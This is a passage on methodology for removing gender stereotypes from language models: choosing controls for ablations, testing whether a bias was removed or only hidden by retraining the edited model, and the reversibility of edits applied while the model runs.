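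The controls for an ablation should be random components of the same kind, in the same layers and equal in number, as in Alam's study. For the removal of a direction, a random direction may be too weak a control. Activations have thousands of dimensions and may barely vary along a random direction, so fixing that coordinate would change almost nothing. A stricter control would use directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the gender direction.

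To check whether an edit removed a gender stereotype or only hid it, an engineer can briefly train the edited model on text unrelated to gender and then measure the stereotype again. If it returns, the edit probably only hid it. Retraining on a few stereotyped sentences gives a result that is harder to interpret, because a model can learn a new bias quickly. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma-3 12B consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. Training the model on an invented stereotype of similar difficulty would provide a baseline. If the old stereotype returns after ten examples and the invented one takes a thousand, traces of the old one probably remained after the edit.

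Edits made while the model runs, such as Karvonen and Marks's, leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch the edit off gets the original bias back without any training. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection. An edit that works well can do the same if the next user can leave it out.
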